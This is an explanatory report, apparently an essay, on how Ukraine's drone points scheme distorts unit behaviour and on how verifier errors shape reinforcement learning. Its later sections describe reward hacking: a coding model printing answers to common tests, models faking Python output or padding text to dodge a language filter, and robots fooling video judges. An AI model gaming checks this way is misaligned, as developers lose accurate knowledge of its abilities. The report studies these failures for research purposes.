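Orders limit all of these distortions. Fedorenko, the Achilles commander, said in *Ukrainian computer game-style drone attack system goes ‘viral’* that his regiment was sometimes ordered to destroy low-scoring targets to support a short-term goal. Although the Nemesis brigade regularly ranks in the top five, its chief of staff, Artem Bielenkov, was more critical. He told the Telegraph that the leaderboard "doesn't always show effectiveness, just intensity".

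### How rich units grow richer

Denys N., the pilot in the 152nd Brigade, compared the scheme to football's Premier League, where a club without the right starting squad never catches up. Fedorov approved of the same loop, calling it "a self-reinforcing cycle" in which killing infantry earns drones that kill more infantry.

The loop makes a unit's drone stock grow only if each drone earns, on average, more points than its replacement costs. Suppose a unit uses only basic attack drones, at the June 2025 price of 1.3 points, and attacks only infantry, at 12 points a kill. If one drone in ten produces a confirmed kill, each drone earns 1.2 points on average, slightly less than the price of a replacement, and the stock slowly shrinks. If one in five does, each earns 2.4 points on average, enough to buy almost two replacements.

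A small difference in success can therefore turn into a large difference in equipment. The unit with the higher score may have had easier targets, such as Russians crossing an open field, rather than better pilots.

The points table also determines how many units can earn enough points to replace the drones they use. At 12 points for each soldier killed, a unit breaks even when about 11% of its drones produce a confirmed kill. If drones had cost the same, it would have needed 22% at 6 points and 65% at 2 points. Raising the points for killing a soldier therefore made it easier for units that mostly fight infantry to replace their drones.

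In May 2026, two of the more than 400 units in the scheme earned 18% of the points, according to Brave1 data reported by Petrov. The Security Service's Alpha centre earned 101,074 of the 914,101 points awarded that month, and the Birds of Magyar earned 66,718. Some of this concentration reflects size, since a brigade has many more crews than a company. Points per crew would be a fairer comparison, but Petrov's report does not include them.

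Besides earning drones, top-scoring units get priority access to new equipment, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's Defense Ministry rewards bonuses to drone units based on battlefield results*. They also find it easier to recruit, in an army that is chronically short of soldiers. A member of the 59th Brigade told the Telegraph that newcomers see the strike videos and want to join a popular unit, and that a high leaderboard position also attracts them.

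The scheme is meant to favour effective units, so inequality between units is not in itself a failure. But the army needs to know where the *next* drone would do the most good, and the past results that the table rewards are only a rough guide. A famous unit may hit more targets per drone on average and still have little use for another hundred, because its crews are already flying all they can. A new company with trained pilots and no drones in stock might do more with them.

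### When the suppliers went unpaid

Units can spend points only as long as somebody pays the manufacturers. In September 2026 the Ministry of Defence confirmed that it was late in paying firms for equipment they had already delivered. According to h.ua's *The Ministry of Defence confirmed delays in payments to manufacturers* (2026), Ihor Fedirko, who runs an association of Ukrainian arms makers, said the ministry owed individual firms from 24 million hryvnias (roughly half a million dollars) to hundreds of millions of hryvnias. Small firms suffered most, because they were already struggling to pay wages and buy parts.

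The ministry called the delays "technical". Irta-Fax reported that it blamed planned changes to the points system and the extra procedures required to refinance the scheme with European Union loans. Glavcom, another Ukrainian news site, blamed a new rule on approving spending and bureaucratic delays in parliament. Both accounts could be right if the parliamentary approval was one of the extra procedures. The ministry promised to pay every debt and said it had funds for the rest of the year.

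By then units had ordered equipment worth more than 51.9 billion hryvnias, and suppliers had delivered almost 40 billion of it. The remaining 12 billion or so was for goods still on order, not unpaid bills. The ministry still gave an average delivery time of 7 to 10 days for items in stock, and none of the September reports describes a unit that went without drones because of the debts. But if suppliers had run out of money for parts, units would have faced longer waits later.

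Fedorov had already admitted in spring 2025 that units were killing so quickly that Ukraine could not deliver new drones in time. Rubanyak, the drone company commander whose unit had been waiting since January, told Shevko that six-month waits "demoralize troops". A late reward also does less to change behaviour, because the points table may favour different targets by the time the drones arrive.

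### Did higher points double Russian losses?

Fedorov made the strongest claim for the table in spring 2025, when he said that raising the award for infantry from 2 points to 6 had doubled the number of enemies destroyed in one month, according to Euromaidan Press, citing Politico. He did not give totals for the months before and after.

That claim is easy to confuse with a similar one from later in 2025. Ukrainian officials reported that drones killed or wounded 18,000 Russian soldiers in September 2025, twice as many as in October 2024, and The Guardian attributed the increase partly to the rise from 6 points to 12. The doubling took eleven months, and much else changed in that time.

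More units were taking part. The Guardian's article reports 400 units, up from 95 "in August". The 95 can't be the total for August 2025, because other counts had already passed 400 that June. It may be the total for August 2024, or the number of units that used the new store in its first weeks. If participation had quadrupled since 2024, a doubling of recorded casualties would mean that the average unit recorded fewer than before.

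Russia also changed how it attacked, pulling vehicles back from the front and sending men forward one, two or three at a time. In 2025 it was training troops on motorcycles and planned to equip more than half of its infantry with them, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, June 24, 2025* (2025), which cites Frontelligence Insight. With fewer vehicles to attack and more men on foot or on motorcycles, drone crews would have hit more soldiers however many points a soldier was worth.

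The season doesn't help explain the rise. The Washington Post noted that Russian losses tend to grow in autumn and winter, when there is less cover. October should therefore have been better for drone crews than September, but the September figure was higher.

The number also depends on the reward, because it counts only the strikes that units film and submit. Suppose drones hit 10,000 soldiers in each of two months. Raising the reward from 2 points a kill in the first month to 6 in the second leads crews to film and upload 60% of the hits instead of 30%. The official total doubles from 3,000 to 6,000, even though every video is genuine and Russian losses are the same in both months.

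Units recorded more than 33,000 soldiers struck in December 2025, according to ArmyInform, while the President of Ukraine put the figure at 35,000. Even the lower number is 83% above September's, although a soldier had been worth 12 points since at least June. The total nearly doubled in three months with no known change in the award, which is another reason to treat the earlier doubling as weak evidence of the award's effect.

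Higher points probably moved some effort toward infantry, since units gained from the switch and commanders wanted it. The size of the shift is unknown, but the government could estimate it by comparing all attempts on infantry in DELTA's mission records from the weeks just before and after each points change.

### Goodhart's law

Critics often explain these problems by Goodhart's law, usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Before anyone rewarded confirmed kills, a unit with many of them was probably holding its sector well. Once units earn drones for kills, they can raise their totals in ways that don't help them hold their sectors, and the totals become a worse guide to who is fighting well.

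Al-Majdalani, a graduate student in critical security studies, applies the law to the scheme. He argues that units may prefer high-scoring targets that hardly matter or that other teams are already attacking. He also says pilots may accept riskier missions, and several may use up scarce drones on the same target. Nearly all of this is reasoning about incentives, and he names no unit that did any of these things.

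However, soldiers have described some of it. Dymytro's complaint about strikes on disabled vehicles and Red's account of a "line of drones" match the prediction of wasted drones, and Shevko's account of neglected infantry matches the prediction about high-scoring targets. No comparable account supports the prediction about riskier missions. The reported cases are few and mostly anonymous, so they show that the law applies here but not how much damage it does.

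Ukraine is fighting to hold territory and protect its people, but no video can show how much one strike contributed to that. So with any points table, the government has to reward something it can count, such as dead soldiers or burnt trucks. Michael Kofman of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told The Washington Post that "just killing Russian infantry" would not win the war. He thought Ukraine also had to regain its advantage in drones, coordinate its units better and strike deeper behind the front.

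Al-Majdalani adds that reconnaissance, repair, resupply and holding an exposed position are harder to see in the figures. The government has added awards for reconnaissance and for supply by robot, but the infantry who hold trenches were still outside the scheme in January 2026. The ministry planned to include them later, according to dev.ua's *The Ministry of Defense will expand the "E-points" program*. It would have to decide what to count, which is difficult because these soldiers succeed by keeping the position they already hold.

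### The case for adjustable values

Supporters reply that officials can change the table when it goes wrong. Kateryna Stepanenko, of the Institute for the Study of War, said that crews used to attack "things that are really in front of you", such as infantry and tanks. The newer awards encouraged them to pursue harder targets, including barracks and trucks more than 100 kilometres behind the front. Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone pilot who now analyses combat lessons for the 413th regiment, agreed that points were "absolutely" changing what soldiers attacked. Both spoke to Business Insider for *Ukraine's "e-Points" Are Steering Drone Teams Towards Higher Value Targets* (Low, 2026).

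Stepanenko is the more independent of the two, since Zhluktenko's regiment gains drones from the scheme. Neither can separate the effect of the points from the effect of Ukraine's new longer-range drones, which the same report describes. A crew can't attack a truck 100 kilometres away without a drone that can reach it, however many points the truck is worth.

The other half of the defence, as Laichter describes it, is that individual units choose their own equipment while Kyiv sets the priorities. An officer in Kyiv may know that jet drones are a growing threat, while a crew knows which radio link fails in its valley. Scott Boston of the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, added that the army and manufacturers can learn from the purchases what soldiers want. Murphy, writing in the journal *International Politics*, argues that the scheme is best seen as an innovation in procurement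 and logistics, though one that raises real moral and legal questions.

The changes to the table partly support this defence. Officials tripled the points for a soldier about two months after launch and raised those for a drone pilot within days of a published complaint. A conventional procurement plan would rarely change so fast. But officials made both changes only after someone noticed that units had been rewarded for the wrong thing, and the Russians keep adapting too.

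Officials can also miss a problem because much of their information comes from the scheme. If destroying a raft earns no points, crews have little reason to upload the video, and analysts in Kyiv may conclude that there are few rafts. Reconnaissance footage and complaints from soldiers could reveal the unreported rafts, which would not appear in the table of confirmed hits.

A planned change shows how hard it is to choose the right values. The ministry intended to make points depend on the range of a strike, according to hi-tech.ua's *Aviation, air defense, and snipers will get E-points for enemy damage*. Units would earn more for distant strikes, which are harder to make and to film. But a crew could then pass over a gun that is shelling Ukrainian infantry to strike a similar gun farther away. The bonus for distance would have to be large enough to make distant strikes worthwhile and small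 enough that crews still attack nearby targets, and the right size would change with every new drone.

### Points and the laws of war

In *Ready Soldier One* (Lieber Institute, 2025), US Army lawyers Chad Bird and Michelle Lukomski argue that a scheme like Ukraine's can help soldiers obey the laws of war, which require them to distinguish fighters from civilians. A unit that must film its attacks to earn points creates a record that investigators can examine, and a soldier who knows this has a reason to be careful. The Geneva Conventions also oblige states to punish grave breaches, which in practice requires evidence.

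The argument partly assumes that the scheme rewards only lawful strikes. Bird and Lukomski write that it "presumably" does, but they cite no rule to that effect. They also concede that a unit could simply not submit footage of a questionable attack, and that the hope of points might encourage strikes on incomplete intelligence. They answer the second worry by saying that Ukraine is short of munitions, so units can't waste them on careless strikes. That answer is weak, because a unit that earns enough points for nine new drones with one kill is no longer so short of them.

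The more serious gap is that units choose which videos to submit. A unit that hides a crime by withholding the video loses at most the points for that strike, which is little deterrent. The record would be much more useful to investigators if it included every flight, and DELTA's mission logs and live streams could provide some of what is missing.

The awards also raise a legal concern. In October 2025, killing a soldier earned 4 points more than wounding him, or 10 more if he was a drone pilot. Attacking an enemy soldier who can still fight is lawful, whether or not he dies. But the law forbids attacking a soldier who is surrendering, or one who is too badly wounded to defend himself and does nothing hostile.

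If a strike leaves a soldier helpless, the unit would earn 4 extra points by killing him with a second drone. Replacing that drone takes 1.3 points, so the second strike would gain points on average if the chance of a confirmed kill was above about 33%. For a wounded drone pilot, worth 10 extra points, the threshold is only 13%. The incentive is strongest when the soldier is least able to escape, though none of the accounts of the scheme describes a unit killing a wounded soldier for the extra points.

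The video requirement works against the incentive to kill wounded soldiers for points, because the unit would have to submit footage of its drone striking a motionless, wounded man. This is the kind of evidence Bird and Lukomski have in mind. The protection depends on whether reviewers look for crimes as well as hits, and Bird and Lukomski note that the scheme does not seem designed to let officials question decisions made in combat.

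The 120 points for a capture also give crews a strong reason to spare a soldier who might surrender. A certain kill earns 12 points, so attempting a capture earns more on average if it succeeds more than one time in ten. But a drone can lead a prisoner to Ukrainian lines only if he can walk, so the award does little to protect a soldier too badly wounded to move.

Awarding the same points for a wound as for a kill would remove the incentive for a second strike, and Ukraine may already have made this change. Petrov reported in mid-2026 that a unit earns 12 points for "inflicting a casualty", a term that normally covers both the wounded and the dead. But he may have been shortening a longer list, since the Telegraph still gave 8 points for a wound and 12 for a kill in January 2026.

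## What verifier errors do to reinforcement learning, in theory

Outsiders can't measure how much the drone scheme's errors change how units fight, because they see only the approved claims. In reinforcement learning, researchers can calculate the effect of a verifier's errors, then test their calculations by deliberately corrupting rewards. Most of this work concerns language models whose answers a program or another model marks right or wrong. Some errors only slow the model's learning, while others teach it to fail, depending largely on whether the model can learn to cause them.

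### Errors that depend only on the truth

Suppose a model succeeds at a task with probability *p*. As in the earlier formula for strike claims, *a* is the share of true successes that the verifier accepts and *f* is the false acceptance rate. An accepted attempt earns 1 and a rejected one earns 0. Successes then add *pa* to the average reward and failures add (1 − *p*)*f*:

expected reward = *pa* + (1 − *p*)*f* = *f* + (*a* − *f*)*p*

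With a perfect verifier, *a* is 1, *f* is 0 and the expected reward is *p*. If *a* is 0.9 and *f* is 0.1, the expected reward is 0.1 + 0.8*p*. Raising the success rate from 30% to 40% then raises the average reward by 0.08 instead of 0.10. The 0.1 stays the same whether or not the model improves, so only the slope, *a* − *f*, affects what it learns.

This calculation assumes that the chance of an error depends only on whether the attempt succeeded, so the verifier is as likely to accept one wrong answer as any other. Under that assumption, errors multiply the learning signal by *a* − *f*, which statisticians call Youden's index. When *a* is greater than *f*, the signal is weaker but its direction doesn't change. When *a* equals *f*, successes and failures receive the same average reward and the model learns nothing. When *a* is below *f*, failures receive more reward, and training makes them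 more likely.

### Comparing answers within a group

A common training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), has the model write several answers to the same problem and subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward. It then divides this difference by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which measures how much they vary. Answers that beat the average become more likely. A variant, Dr. GRPO, leaves out the division.

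El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, proved how much of the error-free update remains, on average, under each method. Without the division, the remaining fraction is exactly *a* − *f*. With it, the fraction also depends on the success rate:

remaining fraction = (*a* − *f*) × √(*p*(1 − *p*)) ÷ √(*m*(1 − *m*))

Here *m* is the share of answers that the verifier accepts, *f* + (*a* − *f*)*p*. With *a* at 0.9 and *f* at 0.1, the formula gives:

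| Success rate | Dr. GRPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 5% | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 1% | 0.80 | 0.26 |

Verifier errors hurt GRPO more on hard problems because they cancel most of the extra weight it normally gives to rare successes. GRPO divides each answer's advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards for that problem. When one answer in a hundred is right, the standard deviation is small, so the correct answer counts heavily. False acceptances make the rewards vary more, which increases the divisor and removes most of that extra weight.

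Training on a single group can also reinforce wrong answers. Suppose the model writes eight answers to a hard problem and all are wrong. A perfect verifier gives eight zeros, and the model doesn't change. If *f* is 0.1, the verifier has a 57% chance of accepting at least one of the eight. If it accepts some but not all, training makes the accepted answers more likely. If the errors are random, the verifier rewards different wrong answers next time, and over many groups the mistaken updates largely cancel. They add up if the verifier keeps accepting the same kind of wrong answer.

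### Slower learning or a worse result

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, asked whether errors change only the speed of learning or also where it ends. They derived an equation for how the success rate moves under GRPO. In its simplest form:

rate of change of *p* ∝ (*a* − *f*) ÷ *s* × [*p*(1 − *p*)]²

Here *s* is the standard deviation of the rewards, √(*m*(1 − *m*)). The factor *p*(1 − *p*) appears twice, for different reasons. The algorithm learns by contrasting successes with failures, so it learns little when nearly all attempts have the same result. Also, a change in the model's internal scores moves a probability least when it is already close to 0 or 1.

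Every term except *a* − *f* is positive, so the sign of *a* − *f* decides whether the success rate rises or falls. If *a* is even slightly above *f*, the success rate climbs toward 100%, unless the model never succeeds at the start and so has no successes to reward. If *a* is below *f*, the success rate falls toward zero. Rad and colleagues concluded that when *a* is above *f*, verifier errors change how fast the model learns but not where it ends up.

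They tested this by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, on 10,239 Python programming problems and randomly flipping the verdicts of the test programs. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of a separate set of 594 problems.

| *a* − *f* | False acceptance rate | False rejection rate | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
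| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

The results moved in the predicted directions. They can't confirm that all the models above zero would have ended in the same place, because training stopped after 1,410 steps, when the noisy runs were still behind.

The equation suggests why the two rows at 0.3 differ even though *a* − *f* is the same. At a success rate of 12.8%, *s* is about 0.19 if all the errors are false rejections and 0.44 if all are false acceptances, so the signal is more than twice as strong with false rejections. Above a success rate of 50%, the order reverses and false rejections do more harm. That might help explain why *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* reports the opposite result, with false rejections hurting more. Its experiments used even smaller Qwen2.5 models on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems,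 where success rates may have been higher.

In the same experiments, more computing did not make up for a poor verifier. Having the model write more answers to each problem brought sharply diminishing returns, and the accuracy gap remained.

In theory, one reason a gap could last is the KL penalty, which many developers add to keep the model from moving too far from its starting point. Training then settles where the effects of the reward and the penalty balance. Errors weaken the effect of the reward, so the model settles closer to where it started. El Mansouri and colleagues proved that the final success rate is then strictly lower with errors than without, however long training continues. Rad and colleagues also found that the end point depends on *a* − *f* when there is a penalty, so "rate, not fate" applies only without one.

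The formula does not predict how large the loss will be. El Mansouri and colleagues trained two small models with a false acceptance rate of 30% and a false rejection rate of 40%, so *a* − *f* was 0.3 for both. Qwen3-4B's accuracy on a set of maths problems ended at 24.9%, compared with 52.2% after training without verifier errors. Llama-3.2-3B ended at 52.6%, compared with 52.8%.

### Correcting for known error rates

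If the two error rates are known, an algorithm can undo the errors' average effect. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) models the verifier as a channel that flips the correct verdict at fixed rates and derives two corrections.

The backward correction replaces each reward *r* with (*r* − *f*) ÷ (*a* − *f*). If *a* is 0.8 and *f* is 0.05, an acceptance counts as 1.27 and a rejection as −0.07. A true success then earns 1 on average and a failure earns 0, as with a perfect verifier. Individual rewards still vary, and they vary widely when *a* − *f* is close to zero, because the formula divides by it.

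The forward correction reweights the model's updates and needs only the false rejection rate. Cai and colleagues estimate that rate during training by having a small language model recheck answers that a rule-based verifier rejected. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports that with real verifiers, Cai and colleagues' corrections gained 1.2 to 2.8 percentage points over the uncorrected reward.

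The backward correction subtracts one constant from each reward and divides the result by another. GRPO cancels both changes when it subtracts the group's mean reward and divides by the standard deviation. The correction therefore has to come after this normalization, or the algorithm has to use a different divisor.

Both methods also assume that the verifier's errors depend only on whether the answer is correct. Gupta and Joshi report that, even with the true error rates, the forward correction failed when the answer key contained wrong answers of the kind the model tended to give. Such a correction can strengthen a weak signal, but it can't redirect one that consistently favours a particular mistake.

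### Errors the model can exploit

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) separates random errors from systematic ones. Random errors are equally likely for every answer with the same true verdict, while systematic errors depend on something about the question or answer, such as a format or a keyword. A systematic false acceptance is exploitable if the model can produce its trigger often enough for training to reinforce that behaviour. The false acceptance rate then differs between behaviours, and training can favour those with a high rate.

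An example with invented numbers shows what can follow. A coding model's honest attempts succeed 30% of the time, and the verifier has *a* at 0.8 and *f* at 0.05. Honest attempts earn 0.05 + 0.75 × 0.3, or 0.275 on average. The model also has a trick, such as writing a program that only prints the answers to the commonest tests. The trick never solves the problem, but the verifier accepts it 40% of the time, so it earns 0.40. Training moves the model toward the trick:

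| Share of attempts using the trick | Average reward | True success rate | Overall false acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.275 | 30% | 5% |
| 10% | 0.288 | 27% | 10% |
| 50% | 0.338 | 15% | 26% |
| 100% | 0.400 | 0% | 40% |

A developer who watched only the average reward would see steady improvement. Youden's index, *a* − *f*, would not reveal the problem either. Measured over all attempts, it falls from 0.75 to about 0.40 but stays above zero, so the rule for random errors predicts learning throughout. The rule fails here because the verifier accepts some wrong answers much more often than others.

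An audit before training would have looked reassuring. If the model used the trick once in a thousand attempts, the overall false acceptance rate would have been 5.05%. An auditor who checked a thousand attempts would expect to see the trick once and could easily put it down to chance. The 5% would have been accurate for the starting policy, but training replaced that policy.

*ROC-N-Reroll* (Dorner et al., 2026) found a related limit for systems that use a verifier only to pick among finished answers, not for training. Accuracy after a few attempts generally can't predict accuracy after many.

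The table holds the honest success rate at 30%, but real training may raise it. Honest attempts earn more reward than the trick once they succeed more than about 47% of the time, so the outcome depends on whether the model gets better at the task before the trick spreads. If the problem stays too hard, the trick keeps its advantage. False rejections also help the trick, because honest attempts would overtake it at about 37% if the verifier accepted every true success. Since this verifier rejects a fifth of true successes, a trick that it accepted more than 80% of the time would earn more than flawless work.

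### When a trick spreads

A model can be rewarded only for what it tries, so a very rare trick has little effect at first. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, proved that in a simplified model with a single prompt, wrong rewards for sufficiently improbable answers would barely change the outcome even if the algorithm considered every possible answer. But the proof covers a fixed length of training, and how rare the answers must be depends exponentially on that length, so a trick that is harmless in a short run may matter in a longer one. If the share of attempts using the trick grows in the same way as the success rate in Rad and colleagues' equation, a trick that starts ten times rarer takes about ten times as long to become common.

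Shang and colleagues also show that some verifier errors help. If a model already gives a mediocre answer often, training can make that answer even more likely and delay progress toward a better one for an arbitrarily long time. For example, giving partial credit for a partly working program may keep a model from finding one that fully works. A verifier that wrongly scores the mediocre answer low can therefore speed up learning.

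Egashira and colleagues tested exploitable verifier errors on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, whose true answers they could always compute. In one experiment, the verifier accepted any response containing a chosen word. With error-free rewards, the model reached a success rate of 85.6%, according to Gupta and Joshi. The success rate levelled off at 64.3% when the word was "Certainly" and fell to 0.6% when it was "python".

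With "Certainly", the model mostly opened with the word and then did the sum properly. Its work stayed fairly good but stopped improving, because the verifier accepted every response containing the word, right or wrong. For those responses *a* and *f* were both 1, so *a* − *f* was zero. With "python", the model wrote something that looked like Python code and made up the output instead of doing the arithmetic, much as the trick replaces the arithmetic in the invented example.

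To predict the outcome, Egashira and colleagues measured how often a phrase appeared before training and whether responses containing it were more or less accurate than average. Common phrases led to collapse if the responses containing them were less accurate, and to a plateau if those responses were more accurate. Rare phrases found in less accurate responses usually faded away.

By comparison, the starting false acceptance rate was a poor predictor of how well the models ended up. In another experiment, the verifier accepted wrong answers that were close enough to the right one. The false acceptance rate rose to nearly 100% within about 50 steps, and learning stalled. The researchers then halved the range of accepted errors by allowing only overestimates or only underestimates. This lowered the starting rate, but the models ended up worse, probably because the reward now pushed them to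 err in the allowed direction.

These experiments used one kind of task, and the researchers designed the errors. Gupta and Joshi note that nobody has yet extended equations like those of Rad and colleagues to exploitable errors under group-based training. The theory therefore shows that a small false acceptance rate may lead to collapse, but it can't yet predict which verifiers will cause it.

### Tasks that are hard to verify

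False rejections can also depend on the task, just as some drone strikes are harder to film than others. Suppose *f* is 0.05 for every task, but the verifier accepts 90% of true successes on one kind of task and only 20% on another. Perfect work on the second kind then earns an average reward of 0.20, which a model could match by succeeding 18% of the time on the first. A model that can choose its tasks will increasingly choose the first kind and get little practice at the second.

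Most language models in training can't choose their problems. The developer assigns the problems and compares each answer only with other answers to the same problem. Even so, harder-to-verify problems have less influence on what the model learns. At a success rate of 50%, the average update from an easily verified problem is nearly six times as large as that from a harder-to-verify one under Dr. GRPO, and nearly four times as large under GRPO. If the verifier rejects every answer in some subject, all the rewards are zero and the model learns nothing from that subject.

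If a verifier rejects answers because of their style, the model may learn to avoid the rejections. Egashira and colleagues set a verifier to reject every answer written in English. A Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese. OLMo3-7B, from another model family, padded its responses with repeated English words until the language-detection software no longer classed them as English. Both models then improved at the sums, though later than they would have with a perfect verifier.

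## What experiments with imperfect verifiers have found

Egashira and colleagues chose their verifier's mistakes in advance, which made the effects easy to trace. The verifiers developers use in practice make unplanned mistakes, and researchers usually have to train a model to find out whether it can exploit them.

### Robots judged on video

In 2017, OpenAI trained simulated robots on the judgments of people who watched short clips of their behaviour. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* reports that one robot, which was supposed to grasp an object, learned to put its hand between the object and the camera so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The researchers fixed this case by adding thick white lines to the scene to help the evaluators judge depth. The robot could exploit the evaluators' mistakes because they came from one camera angle, and it could repeat the trick as long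 as it earned a reward.

Vision-language models, which take in images as well as text, now do much of this judging. In *SOLE-R1*, Schroeder, Weng and colleagues (2026) started robots with random movements and rewarded them only according to a model's running estimate of their progress. The robots reached 50% success on 7 of 40 tasks with GPT-5 as the judge, on 5 with Gemini, and on 24 with SOLE-R1, a judge the researchers built for this purpose.

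The researchers also compared the progress each judge reported with the robot's actual progress. When robots failed with GPT-5 or Gemini as the judge, reported progress was mostly high and actual progress low, so the robots had found behaviour that the judge wrongly scored as progress. When they failed with SOLE-R1 as the judge, both were more often low. SOLE-R1's reward was too flat or noisy to teach the task, which is closer to the weak signal that random errors produce.

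All the judges tended to miss brief events, misread objects that were partly out of view, and give credit when an object was merely close to its goal. A version of SOLE-R1 trained only on expert demonstrations was much easier to exploit, probably because its training data included too few near misses.

*From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) describes an extreme case in which a simulated robot learning to assemble a nut collected more and more reward from a vision-language judge without ever completing the task.

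Better judges do produce better robots on average. Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026), in *RoboReward*, trained a real robot arm on two tasks with rewards from three sources and then ran 20 trials of each result:

| Source of reward | Moved a toy onto a towel | Opened a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5% | 10% |
| Human | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward 8B, the researchers' own judge | 50% | 80% |
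| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model for robotics | 10% | 45% |

With 20 trials, the gap between 75% and 50% is five successes and could be chance, but the gap between 75% and 10% is too large to be chance. In simulation, a judge's accuracy on recorded attempts correlated strongly with the success of the robot trained with it (*r* = 0.83). Lee and colleagues concluded that developers can use accuracy on recorded attempts to predict how well a judge will work in training.

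### Robots that learned to open the wrong drawer

That conclusion needs a large qualification. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CriticHack*, trained a robot to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, with rewards from Robometer, a judge that scores video frames. As a control, they trained the same robot on the simulator's own record of which drawer had moved. They then ran the trained robots in simulation and on a real arm:

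| Reward used in training | Success, simulated | Wrong drawer, simulated | Success, real arm | Wrong drawer, real arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 17% | 14% | 11% | 8% |
| Robometer | 27% | 25% | 18% | 24% |
| Simulator's record | 31% | 16% | 20% | 10% |

Robometer made the robot better at the task but also much more likely to open the wrong drawer. A developer who tracked only the success rate would have missed this problem. So would one who had tested Robometer beforehand on random pairs of successes and failures, because it scored the success higher 85% of the time. Most of those failures were attempts that achieved little, which are easy to score low. When the failure was opening the wrong drawer, Robometer scored the success higher only 54% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

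Luo and colleagues explain the result with a standard formula for training under a KL penalty, the penalty for moving away from the starting policy:

new probability of an attempt ∝ old probability × *e*^(reward ÷ β)

Here β sets the strength of the penalty. When β is large, training changes the policy only slightly, and an outcome becomes more common if its average reward is above the average for all the attempts it could replace. Successes averaged 0.64, wrong-drawer attempts 0.61 and all attempts 0.32, so the remaining failures must have averaged about 0.18. Training replaced many of these failures with successes and many with wrong-drawer attempts, because both scored far above the average. Wrong-drawer attempts can become more common in this way even if the judge doesn't score them higher than successes.

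Developers can use the same rule as a test before training. They let the untrained robot make a few hundred attempts, label the outcomes, and check whether any type of failure scores higher than the attempts it could replace. The test gave the right answer in all nine of Luo and colleagues' studies, and they made seven of the predictions before training. In one study, a robot had to stack a red cube that stood beside a decoy cube. The researchers predicted which of three arrangements would lead Robometer to reward stacking the decoy. Training raised the share of decoy stacks from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and cut it to zero in the other two.

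They also found a fix that works in simulation. After each attempt, the simulator returns every object not named in the instruction to its starting position and redraws the scene, and Robometer scores the new frames. A robot that opened the wrong drawer gets no credit for it. This reduced wrong-drawer attempts to about the control's level, including on the real arm. However, the fix requires a simulator that can restore the objects, and the study covers only two simulated tasks, one of which the researchers repeated on a real robot.

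A judge's average accuracy can predict how much a robot will improve, as Lee and colleagues' correlation shows, but it can fail to predict which particular mistake the robot will learn. In these results, their RoboReward 8B, the most accurate of 22 judges on their own benchmark, raised success on the simulated drawer task by 5.9 percentage points but also raised wrong-drawer attempts by 11.6 points.

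### How accurate current video judges are

Chen (2026), in *RoboJev*, tested recent models on recorded attempts by real robots. He reports balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of successes that a judge accepts and the share of failures that it rejects. Doubling that figure and subtracting 1 gives *a* − *f*, the strength of the learning signal in the expected-reward formula:

| Judge | *a* − *f* on one low-cost robot arm | *a* − *f* in unfamiliar labs |
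|---|---|---|
| RoboJev-27B, Chen's own judge | 0.90 | 0.56 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.87 | 0.56 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.84 | 0.48 |
| Robometer-4B | 0.35 | 0.20 |

The comparison slightly favours RoboJev because it saw ten frames of each attempt, and sometimes extra camera views, while GPT-6 Astra and Claude saw four frames. RoboJev had also trained on other recordings of the same robot arm. All four judges' scores were much less informative in labs with other robots and camera positions.

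Some videos don't show whether the robot succeeded. Chen also collected 200 clips that hobbyists and researchers had shared online, and the person who labelled them could not tell in 65 cases. Chen left these clips out of the accuracy figures, but a judge used in training would still have to give them a reward, and nobody could say whether that reward was right.

Developers can make a judge stricter. *VLAW* (2026) reports that a small vision-language model answered "yes" too often when asked whether a robot had succeeded. The researchers then counted an attempt as a success only if the model gave "yes" a probability above 80%, which removed many of the false acceptances.

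A stricter threshold doesn't help when a judge scores a particular kind of failure as highly as it scores successes. In one set of drawer attempts, Luo and colleagues found that Robometer, with a threshold of 60%, accepted 89% of wrong-drawer attempts but only 73% of successes.

### Computer-using agents judged from screenshots

A computer-using agent is a model that operates software by clicking and typing. Its judge usually sees a few screenshots and the agent's written account of each step. For *OSReward*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had three people independently label each of 1,019 runs, then compared 27 judges with the final labels. A harder subset of 284 runs consists mostly of cases on which the labellers disagreed.

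| Judge | False acceptance, all runs | False rejection, all runs | False acceptance, hard runs | False rejection, hard runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 11% | 9% | 30% | 30% |
| GPT-5.5 | 12% | 8% | 32% | 34% |
| GPT-5 | 12% | 13% | 35% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 31% | 3% | 83% | 9% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 54% | 0.2% | 98.5% | 1% |

On the hard runs, Qwen3-VL-30B accepted almost everything, so *a* − *f* was close to zero and an agent could have learned almost nothing from its verdicts. GPT-5 was much stricter, but its *a* − *f* was still only about 0.08. Across all the judges, false acceptances outnumbered false rejections three to one, and the most common error was accepting an unfinished task.

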